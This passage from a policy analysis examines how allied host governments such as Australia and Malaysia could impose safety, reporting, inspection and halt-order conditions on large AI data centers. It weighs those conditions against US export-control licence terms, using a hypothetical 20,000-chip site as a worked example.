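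Testing a model may now raise fewer export control problems than studying a chip, because BIS removed its control on model weights in November. The developer could still refuse, for commercial reasons, to hand over the weights. Confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data even while processing it, could allow a test without a handover. IFP's *America's AI Exports Program* recommends that the US government offer this technology to partners concerned about sovereignty and privacy. But confidential computing would also prevent an inspector from seeing what an uncooperative customer was doing.

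### Orders to stop a run or admit a customer

US export terms do not oblige operators to keep training a model, so an operator could obey a host's order to stop without breaching them. Washington's objection would be political. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host governments, including close allies, may be able to make companies disclose data or change their operations, and that American dependence on foreign sites could give hosts leverage in a diplomatic dispute. A power to halt training would increase both risks, and American officials might respond by urging developers to train their best models in the United States.

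The power would therefore need narrow limits. Belfield proposes halting runs that fail to meet set standards, for instance because the developer gave no notice. A host could also allow halts for imminent danger and let a court review each order within days. The racks for 20,000 GB300s cost roughly $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion, so if they last five years, each day that a mistaken order leaves them idle would waste about half a million dollars in hardware alone.

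Even a justified order might not stop the project for long. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, cautions that legal jurisdiction over a data center may not bring control over its equipment or data. A developer could keep a copy of the half-trained model in another country and resume training there. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes customer checks and usage logs so that access to computing could be revoked across providers. Allied hosts could agree to refuse a run that one of them had halted, but the developer could still move it to the United States unless Washington took part.

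An order to admit a customer can directly conflict with US licence terms. Suppose Australia required a site with 20,000 GB300s to reserve 5 percent (1,000 chips) for companies operating in Australia. If companies with Chinese parents rented more than 200 of those chips in total, the operator would, on a cautious reading, need a US licence to serve them. If BIS refused the licence, the operator could not obey both governments.

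The United States would probably win such a dispute, because the operator will need new chips within a few years. The host could avoid the conflict by letting the operator refuse any customer for whom it would need a US licence. But Australia would then exclude some companies that employ Australians and pay Australian taxes, based on an American definition. No wording of the conditions would resolve the conflict for a host that wants Chinese AI companies as large customers.

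### Reports on an American laboratory's training

The notice Belfield proposes could grow into a full risk assessment covering the model's expected abilities, the developer's security measures and its testing plans. A foreign government, and anyone who stole the file, would then have a description of an American laboratory's next model months before release.

US export terms do not generally forbid a developer from announcing a training run. An announcement could still include controlled technology, and if the model were for the US armed forces, secrecy rules could prevent the company from saying anything. In other cases the US government would have to rely on persuasion. It might point out that each government in a joint scheme is another possible source of leaks. The information-sharing limits in Britain's pending bill would reduce this risk, but they would also keep Japan and South Korea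 from receiving British findings.

The host could instead ask for a short notice containing only the site, the developer, the start date, the number of chips and the planned number of operations. That would be enough for the host to prepare an inspection and ask whether the developer had tested earlier versions. The United States accepted similarly brief reports from Euratom. Officials could read the detailed assessment at the developer's office without taking a copy.

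Alternatively, an American government institute could test the model and tell the host only whether it passed. This would protect more secrets, but the host would have to trust a government with a strong interest in its own companies' success. It would be reasonable for a first agreement if the host kept the right to refuse the run when it received no result.

A site with 20,000 GB300s would need about 58 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a developer could complete three runs of that size between two half-yearly reports. Regular compute reports could show afterwards that a run had taken place, but only advance notice would let a host act before it started.

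### The same site in Australia and Malaysia

Both examples use a hypothetical site with 20,000 GB300 chips made in Taiwan. The chips draw about 40 megawatts and have a combined TPP of 1.2 billion, a hundred times the threshold for Chinese customers. In the first, an American cloud company runs the site in Australia. In the second, a Malaysian company with no American parent runs it in Johor. The table leaves out tax, employment and other rules that apply to any business.

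| Permission or report | US cloud company in Australia | Local company in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| **US rules in force** | | |
| Receiving the chips | No licence | Licence, usually obtained by the supplier |
| Selling chips to another local company | Normally no licence | Licence |
| Renting more than 200 chips to Chinese AI companies | Licence | Licence |
| Regular reports to BIS | None | Any that the licence requires |
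| Other paperwork | Answers to the supplier's customer checks | The same, and written acknowledgement of licence conditions where required |
| **Host rules in force** | | |
| Investment | Treasurer's approval if the business is sensitive for national security | No foreign investment approval |
| Construction | Planning permission, grid connection and any environmental approval | Project approval, Johor's vetting committee, power and water |
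| Cyber incidents | Report within 12 hours for the most serious, if the critical infrastructure law covers the site | Report within 6 hours, if the site is part of designated critical infrastructure |
| Sending chips abroad | Any permit under Australian export law | 30 days' notice if it suspects a weapons-related use; the ministry asks for a form in any case |
| **Host rules proposed** | | |
| Energy and water | Mandatory standards above 30 megawatts | – |
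| Frontier models | Risk assessments, incident reports and outside evaluation, owed by the developer | – |
| **Joint set, if both hosts adopted it** | | |
| Permissions | Any approval needed to start a large run | The same |
| Reports | Customer records, proof of security, compute use, notice of training runs and test results | The same |
| Other duties | Admit inspectors, obey orders to halt, reserve capacity | The same |

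At the Australian site, the joint set would introduce most of the safety and reporting duties, because BIS requires no regular reports there. The proposed energy rule might be a larger burden. At full load, the site would have to put at least

40 MW × 8,760 hours ≈ 350 gigawatt-hours

into the grid each year. The company would have reason to plan for this before any law passed, given the priority rules that A&O Shearman's *Data centre projects in Australia* describes.

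The Malaysian company's US licence might already cover security, customer checks and reports, so the joint conditions on those subjects could duplicate paperwork. Malaysia would need to see the licence to know how much they overlapped. It could require operators to disclose their licence conditions, although BIS or the supplier might object. The joint conditions on notice of training, safety tests and a power to halt would probably still be new.

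Much of the difference comes from ownership, because the American company would not need a licence for the chips in Johor either. The two sites would be treated more alike if the Australian site took on a large Chinese customer. It would then need its first licence, and BIS could use that licence to set security or reporting conditions there.

### Ways to reconcile the two regimes

Allied hosts could agree on a reporting form, or on which rule takes precedence when rules conflict, without US consent. They would need that consent for their audits to count toward US licence terms or for a binding agreement.

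**A shared reporting form.** The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends common standards for transparency and incident reporting among democracies. A form could ask for the chip model and quantity once, and each government could calculate the figure its own rules use. From an entry of 20,000 GB300s, BIS would calculate a TPP of 1.2 billion, a grid regulator a load of 40 megawatts, and a safety agency a capacity of about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations a day. For cyber incidents, a first report within 6 hours would meet the Malaysian, Australian and European deadlines.

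A common form risks giving every government answers that only one of them asked for. A European operator might send BIS personal data that the GDPR does not allow it to send, and an American laboratory might reveal its plans to a dozen agencies. Separate sections with separate recipients would prevent this. Operators would save less work than if they sent a single report to all governments, but they would have to define and count each item only once.

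**US credit for host audits.** BIS has too few staff to inspect many foreign sites. The administration requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would still not fully close the gap. They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors, a system that does not yet exist. BIS could also accredit a host's inspectors and accept their reports in licence applications.

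American officials could reply that a government that wants data centers has little reason to find fault with them. This is a serious problem where the state owns or favours the operator. A joint set of conditions would partly address it, because inspectors from one member could check sites in another, as Euratom's inspectors did. BIS could also repeat a random sample of inspections and withdraw accreditation from an agency that missed too much.

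Credit should start with the location and number of chips, which inspectors can verify best. To check remote customers, Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing the computing capacity a provider has assigned to each one, but they rate this method as only medium in effectiveness. They also recall that nuclear inspectors who concentrated on particular facilities failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program. BIS would still need intelligence and other sources, however good the host's audits were.

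Without such credit, BIS might choose more intrusive methods. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking operators to send randomly chosen chips to a US embassy or similar office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours, starting in places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. They argue the burden would be small. In a study of older Nvidia chips, about 0.45 percent needed replacing each year, which would be 90 chips at a site of 20,000. A host might still prefer that its own officials check the chips on site.

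**An agreement between governments**, such as a treaty, could settle which inspectors may see which information and when a host may stop a run. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) proposes a framework for "digital embassies", which resemble the foreign-law hubs in Saudi Arabia's draft. The framework could help governments decide in advance whose law governs a customer's data, but not whose law governs the chips.

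The hosts may have too little to bargain with. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that middle powers cannot build frontier AI themselves and should concentrate on securing imports. A government that follows this advice may not want to spend its influence on safety conditions. The hosts' strongest reply is that American companies also need something from them. Brookings describes slow grid connections and local moratoriums on new data centers in the United States, while other countries offer abundant energy and quicker permits. But it also says that the United States can connect new sites faster than most countries. Hosts therefore have some leverage, probably enough to get inspections and short notices but not an unrestricted right to stop American training runs.

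Allied host states would have more leverage if they acted together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends that middle powers pool some purchases and capabilities, working inside US-led groups such as Pax Silica where interests align and alongside them elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment proposes that allies fast-track each other's infrastructure investments. A developer that met the joint conditions in one country could then get quicker approval in the others, which would give it a reason to accept the conditions.

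**A clause could say which rule yields when host and US rules conflict.** The host's law could release an operator from a duty that it could not perform without breaking US export law. BIS could likewise release an operator from a licence condition that it could not meet without breaking the host's law, as BIS did for customer lists in its 2024 program.

Such a clause could let the US government cancel a host's safety rule by writing a new export condition. To prevent that, the clause would have to require the operator to identify the specific US prohibition, tell the host at once and apply for any licence that could remove the conflict. The exemption would cover only the document or customer concerned. If the conflict left the host unable to check whether a training run was safe, the host could still forbid the run. The operator would then lose business in that country but would not have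 to break either law.
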